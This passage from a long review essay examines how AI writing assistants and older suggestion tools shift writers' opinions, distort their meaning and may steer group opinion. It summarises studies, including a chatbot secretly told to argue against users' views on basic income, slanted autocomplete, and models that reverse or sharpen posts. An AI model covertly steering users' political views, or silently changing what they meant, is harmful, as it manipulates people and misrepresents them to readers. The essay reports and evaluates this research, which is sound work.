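No study seems to have asked people who wrote with a slanted assistant for their opinions again days or weeks later. Both 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, although the second had also recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. There are hints from two neighbouring fields. Greenwald cites two studies from the late 1960s in which people who had argued for a position themselves kept their new opinion longer than people who had only received a message. Researchers have also followed up participants in several chatbot experiments. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with a chatbot left people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but a chatbot that tried to strengthen their views did not do so.

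*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how the effect fades. In a pilot for the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest had one that gave a balanced account. That week, the first group's opinions were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

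If the shift after co-writing faded at the same rate, the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found on the same subject would be about 0.13 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, though this is only a guess by analogy. The trial run suggests that the effect is more than a few reasons staying on the mind for an hour, but that most of it fades before a distant election. The shift in one answer faded more slowly than the average. For about eight weeks, people who had talked to the favourable chatbot remained less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have kept a factual impression after their overall opinion had drifted back, as the information account predicts, but with only five survey questions this could be chance.

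The main experiment tested repeated exposure. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search and voice input and had registered voters use it for ordinary purposes for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and 632 of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

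After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert arguments would have shifted about 1 voter in 100, and the open conversation 21. The confidence interval for the covert arguments' effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so that effect could well be zero.

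One reason for the weak effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the people never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics halfway through. This can't be the whole reason, because the third of people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third expected to give the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The effect also didn't grow from week to week, which counts against the idea that small nudges add up over time, at least when each nudge is an aside in a conversation about something else.

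The 1-point and 21-point effects were also measured after different delays. The 21 points come from a survey taken directly after the conversation, while most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening to argue within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. This suggests that the effect fades, although people who happen to discuss money just before a survey may differ from the others. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

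### A chatbot and a writing tool

An autocomplete tool's influence also depends on whether people write about the subject. Abortion came up in 0.04% of the conversations on the researchers' platform and immigration in 0.3%, and most emails don't argue about either. The Cornell experiments told people what to write about, so they measured an assistant's effect on people writing about a disputed question, but not how often people write about one. Multiplying that effect by the number of autocomplete users would be the same kind of unsupported inference that Velez and colleagues warn about in experiments with chatbots.

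When the subject does come up, though, a writing tool is better placed to change the user's mind than the covert chatbot was. The teacher writing a post about the maths test has chosen the subject herself, and a slanted assistant can make a suggestion at every pause. In the chatbot study, the sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation. The teacher must also decide what to do with each suggestion, while a chatbot's user can let a remark pass. If people are persuaded by the reasons they produce, as Janis thought, writing gives them more opportunities to be persuaded.

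Unlike autocomplete, a chatbot can answer objections and argue at length, and the open conversations in the study contained 212 words about basic income. But users can recognise an argument, and even the covert version made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and left them less willing to recommend it. Most people in the Cornell experiments, by contrast, found the slanted suggestions balanced. On the evidence so far, the chatbot result is a reason to expect autocomplete to have a small effect in everyday life, but it is a poor guide to the effect on someone who regularly writes about politics.

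### The experiment that would settle it

The experiment would first ask people for their opinions on a dozen questions. A month later, each person would get one of those questions and be randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group would write a post with a slanted assistant, and the second would write one with the same assistant giving balanced suggestions. The third would see exactly the suggestions that somebody in the first group saw, at the same speed, but would only check them for spelling mistakes. The fourth would write without an assistant and be told to argue for the slanted side. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much writing adds to the effect of reading the suggestions, and the fourth group would show how much of the effect people can produce on their own.

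Half of the group given slanted suggestions would then see their finished post with the assistant's words marked. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, the marking should weaken the shift in opinion, because those words would no longer seem like their own. If the suggestions instead changed opinions by drawing attention to one side, the marking should make little difference.

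Every group would answer the same questions again after a day, a month and three months, in surveys that appeared to come from another organisation. Only half would also answer right after writing, because stating an opinion may itself make it last longer.

The study would need to be large, because the effect is small and may shrink. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about 16/d² people, which is 400 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for 0.1. Adjusting for the opinions participants gave a month earlier reduces this number. If those correlate at 0.8 with the later opinions, a typical value among those Vaidis and colleagues assumed when planning their replication, the 1,600 falls to about 580. Allowing for a fifth of participants dropping out, as in the chatbot study, the study would need about 720 people per group and 2,900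 in all, slightly more than Williams-Ceci and colleagues recruited for their two experiments. If the slanted group still leaned towards the assistant's side after three months, and the spelling-checker group did not, co-writing would have changed beliefs. If the gap had closed within a day, the surveys taken minutes after writing would have recorded little more than what people had just been thinking about.

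## Whether an assistant's edits still say what the writer meant

An assistant can misstate a writer's opinion without changing it. The teacher who wants to drop the yearly maths test might ask for a smoother version of her post, skim the result and publish something milder or fiercer than she meant. Her neighbours would then respond to a view she doesn't hold. People who think assistants mainly affect style expect such cases to be rare. The rewrites that Sourati and colleagues tested did mostly keep their content, but that doesn't show that they kept the writer's opinion, because a post defending the maths test and a post attacking it also share most of their content.

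### Small edits to claims

Even a one-word edit can change the meaning of a scientific claim. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" in a description of a material. If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a correct statement wrong. Changing "often" to "always" similarly rules out exceptions. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls this kind of change certainty distortion.

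AI rewriting may not often change a writer's meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had models rewrite claims for reasons common in academic work, such as fixing the grammar or sounding more cautious, and asked them to preserve the meaning. The human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. Even if few sentences change, many documents could contain a change. If rewriting altered the meaning of one sentence in fifty, a report of forty sentences would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one altered sentence.

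In personal stories, the change is more gradual. According to *Voice Under Revision* (2026), rewritten narratives contain fewer markers of events, more looking back on them, and fewer words such as "because" that spell out the writer's reasoning. This happened whether the request was to "improve" the story or only to "rewrite" it. Even if every fact survived, a reader would learn less about how the writer got from one thought to the next.

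### Essays about money and self-driving cars

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that assistants change the conclusions of essays as well as the wording. They paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a GPT-4o mini chatbot, which those 55 could use as they liked. Of the 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with the chatbot, and 27 relied on it heavily.

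The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative (a rise from 40% to about 68% would be the same size), so it does not mean that 70% of essays changed their answer.

Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomised. People without a firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, and they would probably have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would probably give a smaller figure, because the light users' essays resembled the control group's in content.

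One published transcript shows how hard it can be to tell whether the writer or the chatbot chose the neutral position. A participant asked the chatbot for ideas, got a list of ten, and then requested an introduction with the thesis that people need some money for basic needs, but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues present the finished essay as an example of neutral, balanced text, but the participant had dictated its thesis. The list may have suggested that thesis, as Bhat and colleagues' account of reactive writing would predict, or the participant may have believed it all along.

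Compared with the control group, heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

The second test avoids differences between people who choose to rely on a chatbot and people who don't. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

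To measure the change, they used embeddings, the lists of numbers that Sourati and colleagues also used, and reduced them to two dimensions so that each essay became a point on a map. The farther a revision moved an essay on the map, the more it had changed the essay. Students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved essays farther, in roughly the same direction, and into a part of the map where no student's essay had been.

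A large shift in an essay's embedding does not prove that the essay has changed sides, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone. The examples are better evidence. One student wrote that self-driving cars would cause tension and that America was perhaps not ready for them, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The revised sentence still concluded that America was not ready, so it contradicted itself. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added a clause about reaping the cars' advantages.

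Abdulhai and colleagues also say that the models changed essays substantially when asked for minimal or grammar-only edits. The wording of their requests weakens this claim. The "minimal" request was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a new version of every sentence. The grammar request asked only for grammar, but in the main analysis the models also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning and so gave the models a reason to change the argument. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 on one of the embedding scales with the comments and by 0.013 without them. The grammar results therefore show less about how models respond to a simple request for a proofread than about how they respond to ambiguous requests, as many real requests are.

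Their last test compared peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, using about 9,000 papers that had one review written by a person and one that a detector classified as fully AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones (the abstract describes this gap of 0.3 as a full point). The AI reviews also focused less on clarity and more on whether a method would scale up. But different people submitted the two reviews, so the test doesn't show what the reviewers who used AI would have written themselves. They may have read the paper less carefully or been more lenient to begin with.

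### How readers see the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the texts instead of relying on embeddings. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The writers edited the model's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose whether they would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain it.

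Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its author, without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers compared readers' impressions of each writer from the writer's own paragraph and from the AI version. They left out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since those AI texts would probably never have been sent.

Readers thought the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs held more extreme opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and were more confident in them, by 7.8 points. Readers also thought these writers were friendlier, more optimistic, less angry and better educated, with higher incomes. All three models produced similar distortions.

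This seems to conflict with the neutral essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Their participants could ask a chatbot about money and happiness without telling it what they thought, and a model that isn't given a side often presents both. The models in the study by Röttger and colleagues always received at least a number showing which side the writer was on and how strongly. An assistant may therefore make a writer's opinion more neutral if it is given only a topic, and stronger if it is given a position.

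The distortion was also roughly half as large when the writer gave the model a full paragraph instead of a rating or bullet points. Across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it.

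Readers' impressions of the writers also became more alike with AI assistance, varying less on 22 of the 29 questions. Writers who had seemed unusually unsure on their own gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed very sure gained 2.6. Part of that difference may be chance. About ten readers rated each paragraph, so one that happened to get harsh readers would be rated higher the next time whatever the model did. But this cannot explain why the impressions became more similar overall.

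An assistant's edits can also hide how the writer feels. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, estimate that each tenth of a message that an assistant rewrites removes 9.7% of the detectable signs of hostility, but less than 1% of the signs of irony or empathy. When half of the senders polished their messages, a ranking by hostility identified 73% of the hostile senders who had written unaided, but only 6% of those who had used an assistant. Many angry people, and many of the people they email, would welcome this, but the loss matters more to a moderator looking for threats or a manager who needs to know that an employee is furious.

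### Whether writers mind

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited the paragraph a model had produced in only 23% of cases, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63.0%. They had already written their own paragraph before choosing, so they weren't picking the AI version to save work.

When the researchers asked why, 52.1% of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own version had. This is the best answer to the claim that assistants misrepresent people, because a writer's own draft is an imperfect record of what she thinks. The teacher might type "this test is a joke" because she is tired, when she means that it takes six weeks away from teaching fractions. If an assistant turns her notes into a paragraph about the six weeks, readers will see her differently, but they will understand her better. Comparing the two texts shows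 that they differ, but not which one is closer to what she meant.

One reply to this is that the 52.1% is a share of only those who preferred the AI version, which makes it about a third of all cases. A stronger reply is that readers judged writers less accurately from the AI-assisted paragraphs, when their impressions were compared with what the writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. If the assistants had usually brought the text closer to the writer's real position, readers should have been more accurate.

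Both findings can be true if an assistant states people's reasons better than they can but misstates how strongly they hold them. The writers' attitudes fit this explanation. The researchers asked them to rate, from 0 (not acceptable) to 100, how acceptable it would be for AI to change readers' impressions in various ways.

| Impression of the writer or text | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | Writers' average acceptance |
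|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme opinions | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers wanted to sound clearer and objected to sounding more extreme, but the assistant's edits usually had both effects. Writers may not have noticed that they sounded more extreme, or they may have accepted it for the sake of clarity. Warnings about the distortions did not reliably change their choices, so ignorance is probably not the whole explanation.

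Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers might check more carefully when more depends on the text. But those writers may also be in a hurry, which the participants were not.

A better test of who is right would start by asking writers detailed questions about their position, including what exceptions they would allow and what evidence would change their minds. Three groups of readers would then try to predict the writer's answers, one from the writer's own draft, one from an AI edit and one from a professional copy-editor's edit. The copy-editor's version is needed because all editing changes a text, and neither study shows whether assistants distort meaning more than human editors do. A week later, the writers would choose among the three versions without knowing which was which. If readers of the AI edit made fewer mistakes than readers of the draft, the assistant would have made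 the writer's position clearer. If they made more mistakes and the writers still chose that version, the writers' approval would be poor evidence that a text says what they meant.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments by Röttger and colleagues tested whether the distortions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 people played a game with real money, in which each received 20 pence and could pass some to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some back, so passing on more showed more trust. Readers gave writers of AI-assisted paragraphs 1.56 pence more on average. The advantage was 2.49 pence for paragraphs the AI had distorted most and 0.58 pence for those it had distorted least.

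In the second experiment, 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. Again, the advantage was larger where distortion was high (2.87 points), and it was not significant where distortion was low.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that these effects follow from distortion specifically, rather than from AI assistance in general. That conclusion is a little too strong. They measured distortion as the average change across 20 questions, including how clear and informative the paragraph was, and the largest changes were improvements of this kind. Distortion was also greatest where the writer's own paragraph was weak. A pair with high distortion is therefore often a poor paragraph next to a good one, and people understandably trust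 and believe the good one more. An experiment that changed only how extreme the paragraph sounded, and kept its quality the same, would show how much the misleading part of the distortion contributes to these effects.

The gain in trust also depends on readers not knowing about the assistant. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants judged writers after learning how much AI had contributed. The disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in personal messages, though the effect was weaker among readers who knew more about AI.

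### Edits that lean to one side

An assistant that makes everyone sound a little more extreme distorts both sides of a debate, but one that moves every post towards the same side could also change which side seems to be winning. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines this with nine models from five families. The researchers gave the models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, asked them to improve a post or write a new one, and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

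Some smaller models reversed a post's position far more often than gpt-5.6-luna did. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, about three times gpt-5.6-luna's share. Some reversals happened because the model missed sarcasm. One writer mocked the United Nations for being alarmed at ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small Ministral model rewrote the post as alarming news about thinning Arctic ice and ended it with a hashtag for climate action.

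Few people would publish a post that argues against their own view, so the main analysis leaves out every rewrite that changed sides. A bias remained in most cases. Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in one dataset except atheism, where it moved them the other way, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. The bias partly matched the opinions the models gave when asked directly, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, however, the models expressed a positive view but edited posts against it. A model's stated opinions therefore don't reliably predict how it will edit other people's posts.

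The main weakness of the measurement is that no human readers checked the scores of the rewrites. But the classifiers agreed with the human labels on the original posts 87% of the time, and the scores moved in the expected directions when the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to hold conservative or liberal views.

Platforms can also introduce a slant when they explain posts rather than edit them. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which its model Grok adds background to other people's posts. The researchers recreated it from instructions X had published and ran it on 78 posts about abortion from 2016, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. This produced 1,170 statements, which GPT-5.4 sorted by stance. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it.

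The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the imbalance came from the guideline calling for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and without it they found no significant bias. The audit covers one topic and a small set of old posts, but it shows that one line of instructions can bias what readers learn about a post, even when the model and the post stay the same.

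### How a small bias could spread

Suppose an assistant slightly shifts the opinion expressed in each post. Readers adjust their own opinions a little and write posts, which the assistant shifts too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* calculates where this would end, using Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's standard model of social influence. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see in other people's posts, with weight 1 − λ. A higher λ means a more stubborn person.

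The assistant changes the posts along the way. In the simplest version, an opinion x appears in the edited post as mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position towards which the assistant pulls and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives. Averaged over everyone, the first edit moves opinions by (1 − m)(ν − x̄), where x̄ is the average starting opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the average opinion ends up moving by this one-off bias multiplied by

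(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the teacher's town, let's say 0 means dropping the maths test and 1 means keeping it. The average opinion is 0.40, and everyone uses the same assistant, which pulls posts towards 0.60 with m = 0.9. The average post then reads as 0.42, so the one-off bias is 0.02. With λ = 0.3, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.414. The next posts start from 0.414 and read as 0.433, which raises the average opinion to 0.423. The increases get smaller each round, and the average opinion settles at 0.438. The total shift of 0.038 is 1.9 times the one-off bias, which matches the formula.

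The result depends heavily on stubbornness.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.438 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.413 |

With m = 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47. Above that, people's attachment to their starting opinions offsets part of the bias. Either way, the assistant cannot push the average past 0.60, because it pulls towards that point.

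The researchers also ran a more realistic simulation on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the edits they had measured from Gemma 3 12B and having only some users adopt the assistant. When 60% of users adopted it, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the assistant favored the minority view.

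The simulation uses measured edits and real connections between accounts, but it assumes users' opinions and how stubbornly they hold them. The study did not measure whether reading the posts changed anyone's mind. The simulated adopters also send every post through the assistant and never correct the result, whereas real users edit some of it, and many post rarely. In Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the effects of small covert arguments did not accumulate over eight weeks. This is a reason for caution about repeated small influences, although the experiment had no network through which they could spread. The title of the researchers' summary for the public, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues' *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), therefore goes beyond what the study measured.

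A platform could test the prediction by randomly assigning whole online groups to an editing tool with a known slant, a balanced tool or no tool, and surveying members before and some months after. Members who never used the tool would give the most informative answers, because if their opinions moved towards its side, the bias must have reached them through other people's posts. LinkedIn was well placed to run such a test because it offered an AI tool for improving posts for more than two years, but it has since withdrawn the tool.

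## What earlier suggestion tools did and what language models add

Software suggested words to writers for decades before ChatGPT, so some effects of writing assistants may predate them. Researchers have run experiments on most of the earlier tools that supply words, which include spelling checkers, grammar checkers, predictive keyboards and ready-made email replies. The typewriter, the telegraph and the word processor can't be used to test whether the effects are older, because they don't supply words.

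### Spelling and grammar checkers

A spelling checker looks up each word in a list and suggests near matches for any word it doesn't find. Oxford University Press (2007) describes the "Cupertino effect", named after programs that changed "cooperation" to "Cupertino", a city in California. In October 2005, a *New York Times* review of Stephen Colbert's new television show printed his coinage "truthiness" as "trustiness". "Truthiness" wasn't in Microsoft Word's list, and "trustiness" was its first suggestion. The reviewer almost certainly never chose that word, but it appeared under her name and no editor caught it.

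Spell checkers also changed which mistakes people make. According to Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you*, research for a writing textbook found that the programs had removed many once-common misspellings within twenty years. People still used wrong words, partly because the checkers suggest strange substitutes for names and specialised terms.

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues tested whether people trust spelling and grammar checkers too much. They gave 65 students a business letter to correct in Word, with the checker on for 37 and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on a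 standardised test.

The checker helped with the errors it flagged correctly, bringing the weaker students up to the level of the stronger ones. It did harm on the other ten traps. Both groups spoiled correct passages because Word had underlined them. The stronger students were much better at finding the errors Word missed when the checker was off, but with it on they overlooked nearly twice as many and did no better than the weaker students.

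The San Mateo Daily Journal reported average error counts for the 33 undergraduates in the study. Without Word's checker, the stronger students left 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, they left 16 and 17. These figures make the checker look worse than it is in ordinary use, because it was wrong about ten of the fifteen test items and most real letters contain more plain typing errors. Averages above 15 must also include mistakes the students added themselves, or come from a different way of counting. The relevant finding is that good writers stopped looking for errors when they used the checker.

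A checker can also change what a sentence claims. Word underlined "regression" in the sentence "Multiple regression was run", which reports one statistical analysis with several variables. Anyone who accepted "regressions", and then "were" for "was", had reported several analyses instead. The new sentence is grammatical but false, much like the edit from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". So software was changing meaning while correcting grammar before the language models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. Word, however, underlines one phrase at a time and changes it only when the writer clicks. A language model asked to fix the grammar usually returns the whole text, and the writer has to find the changes.

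Grammar checkers also apply rules that are matters of style. Word's checker, which is on by default, flags split infinitives and the passive voice, which many good writers use on purpose. In a 2002 article whose title called Word "the invisible grammarian", Tim McGee and Patricia Ericsson, who studied the teaching of writing, worried that a company's choice of rules had become an authority on grammar for a huge number of people without much discussion among teachers. They did not measure how the rules affected anyone's prose. Research on that seems thin, and *Strategic Error as Style*, Smith's dissertation on Word's checker, calls such tools under-researched in the field that studies how people learn to write. It is therefore unclear whether Word made the passive voice rarer, although its checker would be a natural place to look for an early case of homogenization.

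### Keyboards that lean one way

A predictive keyboard shows a few likely words above the keys of a phone, and the writer taps one to insert it. Five years before Jakesch and colleagues published their experiment, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos reported a small one with much the same logic in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*. They asked 38 people to name four restaurants or similar places, two where they had had a good experience and two where they had had a bad one, and to rate each from one to five stars. The participants then reviewed all four on their phones, using a keyboard that offered short phrases as well as words.

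The keyboard used a simple statistical model of restaurant reviews that predicted each word from the previous four. At each point, the software generated 400 candidate phrases, and a second program estimated how likely each one was to come from a five-star or a one-star review. The software then replaced the likeliest phrases with more positive ones in half of the reviews and more negative ones in the other half, as long as the replacement was at least about 36% as probable as the original. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" because "suggestions" might have sounded like advice on what to write.

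Raters then scored how much positive content each sentence contained, from 0 to 2. Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22 and those written with the negative one 0.98, so a tool far simpler than GPT-3 had changed the opinions people expressed. The gap in scores was about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, probably because even the "negative" suggested phrases were slightly positive on average.

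After each review, the participants gave the restaurant a new star rating. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after they wrote with the positive keyboard and by 0.10 after the negative one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 0.27 stars around the gap of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero or more than 0.4 stars. The top of that range is close to the half-point shift on a five-point scale that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with a language model. This study is the closest that research on older tools comes to testing attitudes, but it is too small to show whether keyboards persuade people.

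The 2018 paper also shows how a slant can arise by accident. The average rating in the three collections of online reviews the researchers checked was between 3.6 and 4.2 stars out of 5, so a keyboard trained on such data learns to suggest praise. The researchers tried to remove the bias by training their model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, but raters still judged the phrases it suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than what the reviewer had written in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear slant, which suggests that one word is usually too short to express an attitude.

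In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) compared writing with ordinary single-word suggestions to writing without them. They had 109 people write captions for twelve photographs each, on a keyboard that always showed three suggested words, never showed any, or showed them only when the model was confident. To compare the captions fairly, the researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have listed it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer saw the list.

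| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

With suggestions always on, writers used about one fewer word that the keyboard would not have predicted. A person might tap "man", for example, where she would otherwise have typed "hitter". Suggestions can also lead people to skip a word. Someone about to write "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested after typing "a" and tap it because that is quicker, leaving out "green". The researchers found at least one place where this could have happened in 69% of the captions written without suggestions. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the data, and a related finding that suggestions led to fewer colour words has the same weakness.

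Writers liked the suggestions anyway. When they were asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, 206 of their answers were for the one that always showed suggestions and 20 were for the one without. They had some reason to prefer suggestions, since the odds of a typing error in the finished caption were about 70% lower with them. Röttger and colleagues' writers made a similar trade-off, mostly preferring the AI version of their own paragraphs.

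These results support the view that style is the main effect, and they show that this effect predates chatbots. They do not quite show homogenization, because Arnold and colleagues measured how predictable the captions were, not how much they differed from one another. Still, if everyone uses more of the words that one model predicts, their texts will probably become more alike.

### Replies that nobody typed

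Google went a step further with Smart Reply, which offers three complete answers to an email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016) describes how it worked in Inbox, an email app that Google ran alongside Gmail. A neural network read the incoming message and ranked possible answers, but it could choose only from a fixed collection of common sentences. Google had built the collection from anonymised emails and grouped the sentences by meaning, and human raters had checked the groups. Another program first decided whether a short reply made sense, and it was designed to exclude emails that raised a sensitive topic or asked an open-ended question. It let through about 11% of messages. Users chose a suggested answer for 10% of the replies they sent on mobile devices.

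The network had a strong bias toward agreement. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of its ten most likely answers accepted and the tenth asked what time. Kannan and colleagues suggest that people accept more often than they refuse, and may prefer to refuse less directly. Indirect refusals can be worded in many ways, which can produce the bias even when refusals are common. Suppose 60% of people accept, split equally among three stock phrases, and 40% refuse, split equally among forty phrasings. Each acceptance then has a probability of 20% and each refusal 1%, so the three most likely replies are all acceptances.

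Google's engineers corrected this with a rule that users had no way of knowing about. If the first two suggestions included a clear yes and none of the three was negative, the software searched again among refusals only and put the best one third. The user asked about the meeting would then see two ways to accept and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The engineers wanted to give people a real choice. They also had a commercial reason, since users chose suggestions about 7.5% less often when the software simply showed the three most likely ones.

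*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) tested how suggested replies affect conversations. In the second experiment, 291 pairs discussed a policy issue by text message. Pairs could use Google's smart replies, a set of positive replies, a set of negative replies, or no suggested replies. Conversations with the negative replies were less positive in tone than those with Google's (an effect size of 0.32) or the positive set (0.35). However, Google's replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggested replies. The abstract's claim that smart replies increase positive language depends more on the first experiment, where the effect was small.

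That first experiment randomly assigned each member of 219 pairs to have smart replies available or not. People rated a partner who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to that partner. They could hardly tell how much their partner used them, and their guesses correlated with actual use at only 0.22. The more they suspected a partner of using smart replies, the worse they rated that partner, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. So smart replies such as "Sounds good!" are a precedent for both the flattering distortion that Röttger and colleagues found in assisted paragraphs and the penalty for suspected use.

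Hohenstein and colleagues also looked at whether the messages people typed themselves changed. In the second experiment, the groups' tone hardly differed once the researchers left out the ready-made messages, so the tone had changed because people sent the suggestions, not because they saw them. In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves, which looks like ordinary politeness in return. The researchers did not test whether anyone's opinion of the policy had changed.

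### The missing pronouns

Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as people type, blurs the line between older suggestion tools and today's AI assistants. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao et al., 2019) describes a large neural language model as the feature's core, so a language model was completing sentences in a popular product years before ChatGPT. In 2018 the feature assisted with 11% of messages sent from Gmail's website, and Gmail had 1.5 billion users, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*.

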